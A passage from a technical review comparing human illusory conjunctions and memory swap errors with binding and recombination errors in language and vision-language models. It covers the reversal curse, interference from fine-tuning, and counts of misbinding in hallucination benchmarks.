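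Prinzmetal, Diedrichsen and Ivry replied in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well* (2001). They accept that people sometimes confuse the target with another item, but argue that this cannot explain many published findings. Donk answered in the same year. The dispute is therefore about how many illusory conjunctions remain after accounting for such confusions.

### Swaps in memory

People also mix up objects they saw clearly but have to remember. In experiments on visual working memory, participants study a few coloured items, wait about a second, and then report the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. An answer close to the colour of a different item may be a swap error, which is the nearest human counterpart to answering with Ann's city when asked about Bob.

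Bays, Catalao and Husain introduced a way to estimate how often this happens in 2009. They treated the answers as a mixture of three kinds:

*p*(answer) = (1 − β − γ) · φ(answer − target) + β · [average of φ(answer − other item)] + γ/2π

Here φ is a bell-shaped curve around an item's true colour, β is the share of swaps, and γ is the share of random guesses, which spread evenly around the wheel. The formula accounts for guesses that land near another item's colour by accident. It cannot separate cases where a person remembered a wrong pairing from cases where they had forgotten the target's colour and gave another one from the display. The estimated share of swaps rose with the number of items.

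Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, found that people were more likely to swap two items when the items were similar in the feature used as the cue. When the cue was a location, for instance, they tended to report an item from a nearby location. The results fitted a model in which colour and orientation are each linked to location but not directly to each other. This is broadly similar to Assouel and colleagues' finding that Qwen2-VL-7B locates an object before it retrieves the object's features.

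The model's neurons respond to combinations, such as a colour at a location, yet it still makes swap errors because the neurons' activity is noisy. This counts against the argument that any network making binding errors must have a compositional code. The model is not fully conjunctive, since nothing in it represents an object's colour, orientation and location together. But noisy retrieval is enough to produce swaps even when each feature is firmly tied to a location.

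Longer-term memory produces conjunction errors too. People who have studied "blackmail" and "jailbird" may later say they saw "blackbird", and they may recognise a face that combines parts of two faces they studied. They accept such combinations more often than items with one old part and one new part. An item with two familiar parts may simply feel familiar as a whole, so these errors need not be misbinding. In the earlier calculation with coloured shapes, a red circle and a blue square together likewise matched "red square" as well as a real red square did. In the memory experiments, people usually have to recognise an item, whereas a language model that credits a paper to the wrong authors has to produce the combination itself.

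### Comparing people and models

Both people and models choose another item's attribute more often than guessing would explain, at least where researchers have checked. The closest match to the human method is Chodavarapu's test of vision-language models. When the models gave a wrong colour, it was more often another object's colour if they could see the picture. Enouen and Galhotra's test with four numbered keys also gives strong evidence, since an invented number would almost never match that of one of the other three keys. But the excess is not universal, as nearly all of the errors in Karim and colleagues' experiments with long stretches of unrelated filler were failures to name any candidate. Many other studies report only accuracy, or count omissions and invented objects together with swaps, so they give no comparable figure.

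The effect of similarity is clearer in models than in people. Treisman and Schmidt found illusory conjunctions as often between very different items as between similar ones, whereas later researchers found that similarity increased them. In models, errors rose with the number of feature triplets and with the number of words the keys shared, and shared features also weakened the index of locations in Qwen2-VL-7B. Models therefore look more like the people in Schneegans and Bays's experiments, who confused items when the cue did not distinguish them well, than like the people feature integration theory describes. The comparison is not exact, because a triplet can involve similarity in the feature the model has to report as well as in the one it uses to find the object.

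The evidence on distance is the least consistent. Moving items apart reduces errors in people when crowding is the cause, but not when the items are already far apart. Language models return neighbouring items more often than distant ones in patched runs, but Ravulapalli and Chadha found no preference for neighbours among errors in unpatched runs. Even in patched runs, separation did not help as it does in crowded displays, since filler between the groups left the blur about the same or made it worse. There is little comparable evidence for pictures, because the experiments described earlier varied the number of objects and their similarity rather than the distance between them. It is therefore unclear whether vision-language models have anything like crowding.

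Load can mean the number of objects or the demands of a second task. People make more swap errors when they have more items to remember, and models likewise make more mistakes with fuller pictures and longer lists. But most experiments on illusory conjunctions use a second task to draw attention away, and there is no good evidence on how this kind of load affects models. Filler text lengthens the input without giving the model anything else to do. The letters in the N-back task do compete with one another, but they all belong to a single task. A closer test would keep the list of people and cities the same and vary how much other work the model had to do before answering about Bob. Even then, it would be hard to know whether the extra work had used up anything that binding needs.

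Handling items one at a time seems to help both people and models. Showing pairs of shapes in separate pictures improved GPT-4v's and GPT-4o's answers, and pointing to objects in turn helped Qwen2.5-VL with searching and counting. Models also followed the human pattern in Campbell and colleagues' search tasks, where extra objects hurt performance only when the target was a combination of features. However, Treisman and Gelade measured response time, while Campbell and colleagues measured accuracy. People can take longer over a crowded display and still get the answer right. A model that answers immediately does a fixed amount of processing before its first word, so difficulty has to show up as errors. Pointing gives the model extra steps, which may be part of why it helps.

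Expectations also affect errors in both people and models. People are unlikely to see a blue sun, and Tulu-2-13B was less accurate when a text gave someone a job that went against gender stereotypes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In most experiments with people, the display disappears before they answer. A language model can attend to its activations for every earlier token while it answers, so it is more like a person who still has the page open. That person would hardly ever say that Bob lives in Ann's city after reading a two-line text. When a model makes this mistake, the cause can't be that the input is gone. This separates model errors from most illusory conjunctions, but not all, because R.M. also made mistakes while the letters were in front of him.

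The word "attention" also has different meanings in the two fields. In feature integration theory, it is a limited resource that people direct to one place or spread over a region. A transformer has hundreds of attention heads or more, and each can draw on many tokens at the same time. One head can attend to Bangkok while another attends to Paris. The shared word is not evidence that models have a limit like the one in people, though they may have one, and Molmo's attention did move from one object to the next as it counted.

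It is hardest to establish whether a model has any counterpart to seeing a red X that was not there. Treisman and Schmidt argued that people perceive the false combination because the errors occurred in matching tasks as well as in spoken reports. People can also describe what they see, as R.M. did. We can't tell from a model's answer alone whether a wrong pair formed earlier. The closest equivalent evidence would be a probe that detects the pair "Bob, Paris" in the activations before the model answers, together with an intervention showing that the answer depends on it. Feng and colleagues' results on stereotypes come closest to this, because the decoded pairs were sometimes wrong in the same direction as the answers.

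When a probe finds the right pair but the model still gives the wrong answer, the error is more like a human slip of the tongue than an illusory conjunction. Gong's N-back results suggest that many errors are of this kind, and Ravulapalli and colleagues found the correct pair in about a fifth of errors. If most binding errors in language models were like this, they would resemble illusory conjunctions in content but not in how they arise.

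### Blurred locations and blurred positions

The argument over location uncertainty closely resembles the one over retrieval by position. Ashby and colleagues replaced free-floating features with features whose locations are uncertain, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced an exact index of list positions with an imprecise one. Both new models use a bell curve, predict that near neighbours will be confused most often, and fit the data better than the models they replaced. Both fields also have errors that the curve does not predict, such as illusory conjunctions across the visual field and wrong answers from distant parts of a list.

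The similar error patterns in people and language models can have different causes, since almost any noisy measurement of position would produce the same curve. Human uncertainty concerns places in physical space and grows with distance from the centre of gaze. The index in a language model records order in a list and is most precise at both ends. The resemblance therefore does not show that language models have limited attention, or that an explanation which fails for people must also fail for models.

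The methods used to study illusory conjunctions in people transfer to models more safely than the explanations do. The human debate suggests that researchers should separate near errors from distant ones before looking for a single cause. It also suggests that they should check Donk's alternative, in which a person picks the wrong item and reports its colour correctly. Language models can make the same kind of mistake. When Prakash and colleagues changed the pointer, Llama-3-70B retrieved the wrong drink although every later step worked normally. That answer counts as a binding error under the definition used here, even though the links between containers and drinks were intact.

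Asking for two attributes of the same item is one way to tell these cases apart. *Independent Sampling of Features Enables Conscious Perception of Bound Objects* did this with people who were uncertain where or when the target had appeared, and compared their errors in reporting its colour and its identity. The results suggest that people select each feature separately. If someone reports a neighbour's colour on 20% of trials and a neighbour's identity on 20%, independent selection would produce both errors together on 4% of trials, whereas picking the wrong item as a whole would produce them together on up to 20%.

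The same test would work for a language model. A text could give Ann and Bob a city and a job each, and a researcher could ask for Bob's city in one run and his job in another. If the model gives Ann's answer to both questions far more often than the separate error rates predict, it has probably confused the two people. If the errors are unrelated, the model is mixing up each attribute separately. This would not show which step failed, because a model could select the right person for one question and the wrong person for the other. It would still be more informative than a single wrong city, which is all that most experiments on language models record.

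## Whether errors in context and errors of recall have one cause

When a model answers a question about Bob with the city that the prompt gave for Ann, it makes much the same mistake as when it recalls Einstein's birthplace as Marie Curie's. Researchers disagree about whether both are binding failures, and part of the disagreement is about what "binding" means.

In the narrow sense, binding happens in a model's activations while it reads a prompt. A binding ID, for instance, lasts only as long as its prompt. On this view, the error about Curie is not a binding error, because the prompt contained no pairs of entities and attributes for the model to mix up.

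Wang and Sun (2025) define binding more broadly in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They distinguish perceptual binding, which combines features of the input into a concept, from conceptual binding, which joins what a system learns at different times into unified long-term knowledge. For example, someone who reads about the host of the 2024 Olympics in one article and the centre of the French Revolution in another connects both to a single concept of Paris. Under this definition, a model that fails to keep its stored concepts whole and separate also has a binding problem.

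Wang and Sun cite Feng and Steinhardt's work as evidence that transformers handle perceptual binding well, and they look for the source of errors in conceptual binding. But much of their other evidence concerns an easier task, joining pieces of a name such as "Tom" and "Smith" into one entity. Success at that task doesn't show that models reliably keep Tom's city apart from Mary's. Calling errors in context and errors of recall "binding errors" in the broad sense also doesn't show that they have a common cause, which depends on how each kind arises.

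### The reversal curse as a binding problem

Wang and Sun's main example is the reversal curse. A model that has learned from its training text that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often fails to identify Mary Stone's husband. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which named the effect, reports a test in which a small version of GPT-3 learned to give invented people's names from their descriptions. It was right 99.9% of the time in that direction and 0.0% of the time when giving descriptions from names.

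To test whether transformers can learn reversal at all, Wang and Sun first removed the names, giving every entity and relation its own vector. They trained ordinary transformers on facts about two groups of entities. For the first group, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so the models could learn the rule. For the second, it contained each fact in only one direction, and the test used the other. Scores were mean reciprocal ranks, which count 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. The models scored 0.81 to 0.89 with 2,500 entities in the first group and 0.86 to 0.98 with 100,000.

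Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained models to predict the names as ordinary language models do. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0%, regardless of network depth. The rule was evidently learnable, so something about working through names must have kept the models from learning it. Wang and Sun propose two causes.

One cause is inconsistency between a model's representations of the same person. The early layers build a representation of Mary Stone from her name when she is the subject of a question, while the late layers build one that predicts her name when she is the answer. If the two don't match, what the model learned about Mary as an answer doesn't help it answer questions about her.

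The other is entanglement, in which learning about one entity changes the representation of another. Suppose an MLP block in the early layers produces the vector *a* for Tom by adding up columns of its weights, *v*(1), *v*(2) and so on, each multiplied by how active the corresponding hidden unit is. Let α be the list of these activities for Tom and β the list for Mary, whose vector is *b*. Training can move *a* and *b* only by changing the columns, which both of them use. If *g*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) are the directions in which training is trying to move the two vectors, and η is the step size, then one step changes them by

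Δ*a* = η(α·α)*g*(*a*) + η(α·β)*g*(*b*)

Δ*b* = η(β·β)*g*(*b*) + η(α·β)*g*(*a*).

The product α·β measures how much the two sets of active units overlap. For example, suppose each person activates two units at strength 1, η is 0.1, and training pushes Tom's vector in the direction (1, 0) and Mary's in the direction (0, 1).

| Units in common | α·β | Change in Tom's vector | Change in Mary's vector |
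|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| One | 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Both | 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |

If Tom and Mary share one unit, what the model learns about Mary changes Tom's vector half as much as it changes hers. If they share both units, the step changes the two vectors identically and does not separate them. Tom's vector changes even when the step has nothing to do with him. If *g*(*a*) is zero and one unit is shared, his vector still changes by (0, 0.1).

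The equation covers a single layer and ignores the residual stream, but Wang and Sun argue that the distortion accumulates over layers. They also say that overlap is harmful only during learning, and that shared structure is otherwise harmless and often useful. Campbell and colleagues instead attribute errors with pictures to overlap that occurs while a model is handling several objects at once.

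### A design that learns reversal

Wang and Sun tested the two causes by changing the model. To make representations consistent, they used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the internal vector of the next concept instead of the next token. Training required the model to pick the right entity's vector out of all those in the batch, so the vector for Mary as an answer had to match the vector for Mary as a subject. After this training, the model could reverse facts, though deeper models did so less well.

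When each first name and each surname belonged to 20 entities instead of the default ten, the performance of deeper models fell almost to zero, as the entanglement account predicts. Wider layers helped a little. Replacing the block that recognises names with a memory layer, which activates only a few of a very large number of units, helped much more. The two networks had almost the same number of parameters (61.1 million with wider layers and 61.4 million with the memory layer), so capacity was not the obstacle. But a memory layer didn't help at all in a standard transformer without JEPA, so in these experiments inconsistency had to be fixed before the memory layer could help.

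The researchers built their knowledge of the task into the design. They told the model where each concept was in the text, and they made the memory layer treat each name as a separate entity, which would hinder learning whenever one person has two names.

### Other explanations of the reversal curse

A model could also fail at reversal without confusing one person with another. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer trained only on facts of the form "Alice's husband is Bob". They proved that, when asked for Bob's wife, the model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other candidate. Training never created a link from Bob to Alice, so the failure does not come from interference with that link.

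Ma and colleagues then added statements that contain no new facts, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". An ordinary model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then correctly answered about half of the reversed questions on 100 invented couples, compared with almost none before. Reversal can therefore be learned without Wang and Sun's special architecture, although the result is fragile. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on one training setting, and the models also learned a shortcut that wrongly identifies Bob as his own wife. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. This is consistent with Wang and Sun's view that names are part of the difficulty, but Ma and colleagues varied the length of the names, not how much they overlapped.

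Success at reversal also does not show that a model has stored a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied two training methods that make the model fill in hidden parts of a sentence. On facts about fictional celebrities, models trained with these methods answered 86.4% and 45.0% of reversed questions correctly. When the researchers never hid the first entity, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to 0%. The successful models' activations for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive step leading from one to the other. The models seem to have stored two separate entries. However, the probe could have missed a nonlinear link, and the study did not examine Wang and Sun's design, which might work differently.

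Models handle the same facts much better in a prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on reversed questions about fictional celebrities. With all the facts in the prompt, the model was almost perfect. After fine-tuning on them, its accuracy was near zero, although guessing among the four names it could choose from would have given 25%. The gap was smaller with nonsense words, and fine-tuning did produce some reversal when the facts belonged to a larger structure of related knowledge.

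Gur-Arieh and colleagues' reflexive mechanism may explain why the prompt matters so much. When "Tim loves tea" is in the prompt, a model can follow a pointer from "tea" back to Tim, but fine-tuning on the sentence doesn't similarly push the weights to store a link in that direction.

The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to give as answers, whatever the description said. Its mistakes are recombination errors, since each joins a real description from the data to somebody else's name. But the model preferred the wrong name because it had been an answer before, and nothing in Lampinen and colleagues' result suggests that the name had to resemble the right one. Entanglement may help explain why models don't learn the reversal rule, but it may not explain which wrong name they then produce.

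### New facts that damage old ones

The entanglement equation also predicts that training a model on facts about one entity will damage its recall of facts about similar ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. Accuracy on those peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training set contained only facts the model could already recall.

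The researchers next invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names mixed from those of real places, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million places with mixed names lowered its score on real cities by 39 points, while learning places with random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. A shortage of storage space should have caused similar damage in both cases.

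In further tests, each with 10,000 new places, they replaced some tokens in the mixed names with pieces of random identifiers. They measured similarity before fine-tuning, as the average cosine similarity between the model's last-layer representations of the new places and those of real cities.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real cities |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
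| Mixed names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Mixed names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Mixed names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rises with overlap, though not in proportion to it: similarity is 1.6 times as high in the last row as in the first, and the loss is about five times as large. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of memory in which each subject has a key, a vector that serves as its address. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of a country *y* for Milan by

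η × (how far the lesson favours *y*) × (key of Bergadena · key of Milan).

This has the same form as the cross term in Wang and Sun's equation. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy only when the accumulated changes make it rank another country above Italy, so a modest increase in overlap can make it forget many facts at once. The researchers claim only that their theory predicts the order of the four rows.

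The words "Bergadena" and "Milan" hardly resemble each other, but the model apparently represents both as cities, and a probe for "is a city" put the four kinds of name in the same order. Wang and Sun's entities overlapped because they shared parts of their names, so the two studies support the same equation with different sources of overlap. The measure of forgetting counts every lost answer, whichever country replaces the right one, so it shows that overlap destroys correct recall but not how often the model answers with the new place's country.

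### Addresses and contents in recall

Attention retrieves an item from the context by matching a query against keys, then copying the corresponding values. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether recall of stored facts uses keys and values in the same way, using seven models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They took pairs of equally long prompts with the same structure but different right answers. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its attention keys, values or both with those from the other prompt, and restored the originals after the model produced the first token.

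Replacing only the values made the models give the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, and replacing both keys and values made them give it every time. When only the keys were replaced, the models rarely gave the other answer, but their accuracy on the original question dropped to between 30% and 40%. Dinh and colleagues compare this result to forgetting, in that the content is still available but the model can't find it.

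The experiment shows that recall also uses addresses and contents in the activations. It is weaker evidence about where facts are stored. If subject enrichment happens before attention reads the values, the swap may simply supply another subject's facts. A complete change of answer is unsurprising when both keys and values are replaced, because attention then has very little of the original prompt left to read.

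A wrong address has different effects in context and in recall. When Assouel and colleagues swapped keys between two objects in one picture, the model reported the other object's colour, because the wrong address held a second object. A prompt that asks about a single stored fact has no second subject at another address, so a wrong address mostly produces a failure to recall. Producing the Curie error in this way would require something more, such as another scientist's attributes among the contents at Curie's name.

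### When the answer is in the prompt

The two kinds of knowledge can also compete directly. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-chat questions about films, along with short statements that contained the answer, such as a film's release year. They measured how much attention went to the statements linking the question to the answer, and how closely the model's activations matched the most similar supporting statement while it wrote its answer. They split both measures at their medians, which gave four groups with very different error rates.

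| Attention to the linking statements | Similarity to the statements | Errors, one-step questions | Errors, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

At either level of attention, errors were more common when similarity was low. The researchers conclude that the MLP blocks fail to take up the information provided and the model reverts to stored knowledge. They infer this from correlations, and on one-step questions similarity accounts for only about 2% of the variation in whether an answer was wrong. The similarity score also doesn't show where a wrong answer came from. The model may name the director of another film in the prompt, which is a binding error, or a director it learned about in training, which is a reversion to stored knowledge. Even when it makes a binding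 error, its activations may closely match one of the statements.

It should be possible to distinguish errors in context from errors of recall by examining a model's activations. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), activations for answers from the prompt and answers from memory overlapped in the early layers of three models and separated from the middle layers onward. This suggests that the two processes differ at some point, but they may still share much of the same computation.

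*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied conflicts between prompt and memory, and identified "memory heads", which promote the remembered answer, and "in-context heads", which promote the one in the prompt. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that each group promotes only one kind of answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that some heads in Gemma-2B can promote either answer, depending on the prompt. Its prompts gave a false capital for a country. When the false claim was a single sentence, disabling one head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, disabling the same head lowered that probability by 0.17. Two of the four most influential heads showed this reversal. Errors in context and errors of recall could therefore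 have a common cause, though a head can be involved in both processes without being where either fails.

### How much the two failures share

The strongest evidence for a common cause is that similar addresses lead to errors in both cases. In context, models confused numbers whose keys shared words and pairs whose tags were too close together. In recall, Kaplan and colleagues' new places did more damage when they resembled real cities. But any memory that finds its contents by similarity can have this problem, so the shared pattern doesn't show that one component of the model causes both kinds of error.

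The two kinds of error also seem to arise in different places. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but just 1.0% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93.1%. When they updated only the MLP blocks, it learned 94.1% of the new facts, but its accuracy on old ones fell to 78.2%. The loss of old facts therefore comes with changes to the MLP weights. Binding errors in context can occur without any weight change, and researchers have produced them by altering tags, pointers and attention keys during a single run.

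The two kinds of error also differ in timing, though less sharply. Training on new facts can damage an old one months before anyone asks about it, whereas an error about Bob's city can't arise until the prompt mentions it. But some errors of recall also arise while the model is answering. Zhang and colleagues' decoding method recovered overshadowed facts without retraining, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering helped models recall facts they had stored. Both kinds of error may therefore involve competition during retrieval, even if only errors of recall involve damage during training.

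Some remedies work for only one of the two kinds of error. Self-distillation penalises a model during fine-tuning for departing from its own earlier predictions. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, it reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new ones. It has no obvious use for a pair that first appears in a prompt. Repeating the right pair near the question often corrects errors in context. It would also correct an error of recall, but only by putting the answer in the prompt, so that the model no longer has to recall it.

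### An experiment to decide the question

Lampinen and colleagues' comparison is partly suited to testing for a common cause, because it gives one model the same facts in context and through fine-tuning. But it tests reversal, which fails after fine-tuning for reasons that may not involve confusing two entities. To test for a common cause, researchers would need to query facts in the direction the model learned them and vary how similar the entities are.

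For example, a researcher could invent several hundred people, each with a home city, and pair them so that the two names range from very similar to unrelated. The model would learn half of the pairs through fine-tuning and see the other half only in prompts. A second copy of the model would reverse the halves, so every pair would appear in both conditions. The researcher would adjust the amount of training and the length of the prompts until accuracy was about equal in the two conditions, then measure how much more often than chance a wrong answer named the city of the other person in the pair.

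If the same pairs produced errors in both conditions, that would suggest a single cause but not establish it, since similar names could cause errors through two separate mechanisms. To settle the question, the researcher would need to intervene on errors the model made on its own. The researcher would remove the part of the activations that the two people share, at the person's name in the question, and in a control run would remove a random part of the same size.

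If separating the two addresses when the question arrives repaired a similar share of both kinds of error, the model would be confusing similar addresses during retrieval, whether the fact came from the prompt or from the weights. If it repaired only the errors in context, the errors of recall would more likely come from damage during training, and self-distillation during fine-tuning should then reduce them without changing the errors in context. A mixed result is quite possible, because Kaplan and colleagues found that learning overlapping names also shifts the representations of the old entities, and separating the addresses would not reverse that shift.

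## How many false outputs are binding errors

To count binding errors, a researcher has to record where the content of each wrong answer came from. Most error analyses record other things, such as whether an answer contradicts the input or which part of a system failed, so few published figures count binding errors separately.

### Where existing classifications put them

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into 11 types. If a model answers that Bob lives in Ann's city, the error is classed as a contradiction of the input. The answer "Oslo" is classed the same way when nobody in the input lives there. If a model says from memory that Marie Curie was born in Ulm, the error could be a "factual recall error", meaning a single wrong fact, or a "factual inference error", which covers confusion between individuals as well as confused dates, missing details and reversed causes.

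Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a legal study of how regulators treat hallucination, list "conflation of facts" as a separate type. But their example of an "entity error", the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, also joins one inventor to another's invention. Neither this study nor *HAD* reports how often each type of error occurs naturally, because the legal study contains no counts and GPT-4o inserted the errors in *HAD* into correct texts on request.

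Studies of retrieval-based systems, which look up documents and pass them to a model, count natural errors, usually by the stage at which the system failed. *STEM* (2026) attributes 57.3% of wrong answers to faulty retrieval and the other 42.7% to hallucination by the model. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, classifies every wrong answer as a "reading error" if the model had the right evidence. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) divides such cases into failures to extract the exact answer (33%), failures to work out the right result from the evidence (30%) and some smaller groups. An answer about the wrong entity could fall into either of the two large groups.

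The classification in *KohakuRAG* (2026) comes closer to recording where a wrong number came from. A program checks whether the number is off by a power of ten, which suggests a wrong unit, or by less than 10%, which suggests rounding. It labels all other wrong numbers "value selection". Checking which of those numbers appear next to a different entity in the retrieved documents would give a count of likely binding errors.

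In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose dividing errors by whether the model can be brought to answer correctly. They rephrase a question the model got wrong, vary the instructions and change how the model samples its words. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation, unless the model sometimes expresses uncertainty. They put those errors in a third category and don't count them as hallucinations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on general-knowledge questions. With ten rephrasings, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. Inviting the models to express uncertainty changed these shares to 64%, 4% and 32%.

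The split between semantic illusions and confabulations is useful for choosing a remedy. Without that invitation, uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. However, the split doesn't identify the source of the wrong content. If a model first says that Curie was born in Ulm and then answers "Warsaw" when the question is rephrased, the error is a semantic illusion, and it would still be one if the first answer were an invented town. Recombination errors and fabrications can each be either semantic illusions or confabulations.

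The test would also work badly for binding errors, which Kim and colleagues did not study. A model that has lost the pairing between two people and two cities would guess correctly half the time. If its guesses were independent, at least one of ten rephrasings would produce the right city 99.9% of the time, so nearly every error would count as a semantic illusion. With eight candidate cities, the figure is still 74%. The general-knowledge questions have far more possible answers, so a lucky guess is much less likely.

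### Errors in long streams of updates

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, recorded where wrong answers came from. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque", with 3 to 300 values per category. The models then had to give either the first or the latest value for a category. A program compared each wrong answer with the whole stream. Their table covers 15,162 errors from 54 models.

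| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value found nowhere in the input | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly right but inexact | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Less than 1% of these models' errors were values from outside the input. The large group of same-category errors are not binding errors, because the input did assign these values to the right category, as it did with the outdated diets in Guo and colleagues' dialogues. The model confused only their order. When only three values competed, the wrong answers tended to come from late in the stream if the model was asked for the first value, and from early in the stream if it was asked for the latest.

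The third row shows hardly any binding errors. This is weak evidence that models rarely confuse entities, because each value made sense for only one category. "Baroque" cannot be a programming language, so a model could match values to categories by meaning, without remembering any pairing from the input. A better test would use categories that share values. Chattaraj and Raj mention a medical system that tracks one patient's blood pressure. If the stream contained readings from several patients, the model would have to remember which reading belonged to which patient, because it could not work that out from meaning.

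An earlier study, *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), used almost the same task and found that the type of error changes with load. (These are not the Wang and Sun who studied the reversal curse.) Models had to give the latest value of each of 46 categories after up to 400 updates per category. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the right one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and a small but growing share appeared nowhere in the prompt. That share kept growing under the heaviest load, although many errors still came from the first few updates.

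The two studies' findings on invented values differ. Chattaraj and Raj combined errors from every level of load, but this is unlikely to have hidden a large rise in invented values, because models failed far more often under heavy load. The choice of models or the way each study matched answers to the input may explain the difference. Wang and Sun's breakdown also has no class for values that belonged to another category, so it gives no figure for binding errors. Still, if the mix of errors shifts with the number of updates, no single percentage describes a model. In Karim and colleagues' experiments, changing the filler text similarly changed the mix of errors.

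### Wrong colours in crowded pictures

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, built a test to count the binding errors models make about pictures. They chose 524 images that contain groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and recorded each object's position and colour. The 9,580 questions ask for the colour of an object at a given place, the place of an object with a given colour, the colour of an object's neighbour, or whether a statement such as "the middle car is red" is true. Xu and colleagues count a wrong answer as misbinding if it matches another object in the group.

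Misbinding occurred on an average of 19.84% of questions in five open models and 7.55% in two commercial ones. In six of the seven models, it was more common than answers that matched nothing in the group. The table's two right-hand columns cover only the 4,261 questions that ask for a colour. For the last column, the researchers cropped the picture around the object in question and asked about the object shown.

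| Model | Misbinding, all questions | Share of wrong answers | Misbinding, colour questions | The same, picture cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.0% | 75% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 19.0% | 66% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.6% | 67% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0% | 60% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7% | 57% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (commercial) | 9.3% | 50% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
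| Gemini 3.5 Flash (commercial) | 5.8% | 29% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Not all of this is misbinding in the strict sense. When the question asks for a place, any wrong place in the row belongs to another object, so every such answer counts as misbinding even if the model guessed. Colour questions are a fairer measure because a wrong colour may not match any object in the group. On those questions, misbinding ranged from 25% of wrong answers in Gemini 3.5 Flash to 66% in LLaVA-1.5. If a model guessed evenly among eleven colours in a group of three differently coloured objects, 20% of its wrong answers would match another object, which is close to the Gemini 3.5 Flash rate but far below the LLaVA-1.5 rate.

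The cropped pictures raise a more serious doubt. If models had taken the wrong colours from neighbouring objects, removing the neighbours should have removed most of these errors. On average, the open models' rate fell only from 21.0% to 13.6%, although more than half of LLaVA-1.5's errors disappeared, and the commercial models' rate rose from 8.0% to 9.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that cropping is not a reliable remedy. The results also suggest that many of the errors were misread colours that happened to match a neighbour, as when a model calls a dark blue car black and the next car is black. The cropped rate is only a rough baseline, because a crop can include parts of a neighbour and removes context that may help the stronger models. Still, the test gives good evidence of misbinding in three of the open models and little in the two commercial ones.

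About 81% of the misbound answers matched an object immediately next to the right one. If the models had picked wrong objects at random, about 60% would have done so, because most of the groups have only three objects and the middle one is next to both of the others. The excess of roughly 20 points contrasts with Ravulapalli and Chadha's finding that language models did not favour adjacent items. Part of it could come from the questions about neighbours, where a model that confuses left and right may give the colour of the object on the other side. Xu and colleagues measured order in the row, not distance in the picture, so their results cannot show whether physical closeness matters.

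### Two people in one biography

In longer texts, binding errors can be hard to notice because every statement is true of someone. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models to write biographies from Wikipedia passages about people who share a name. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote of a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a figure from American football.

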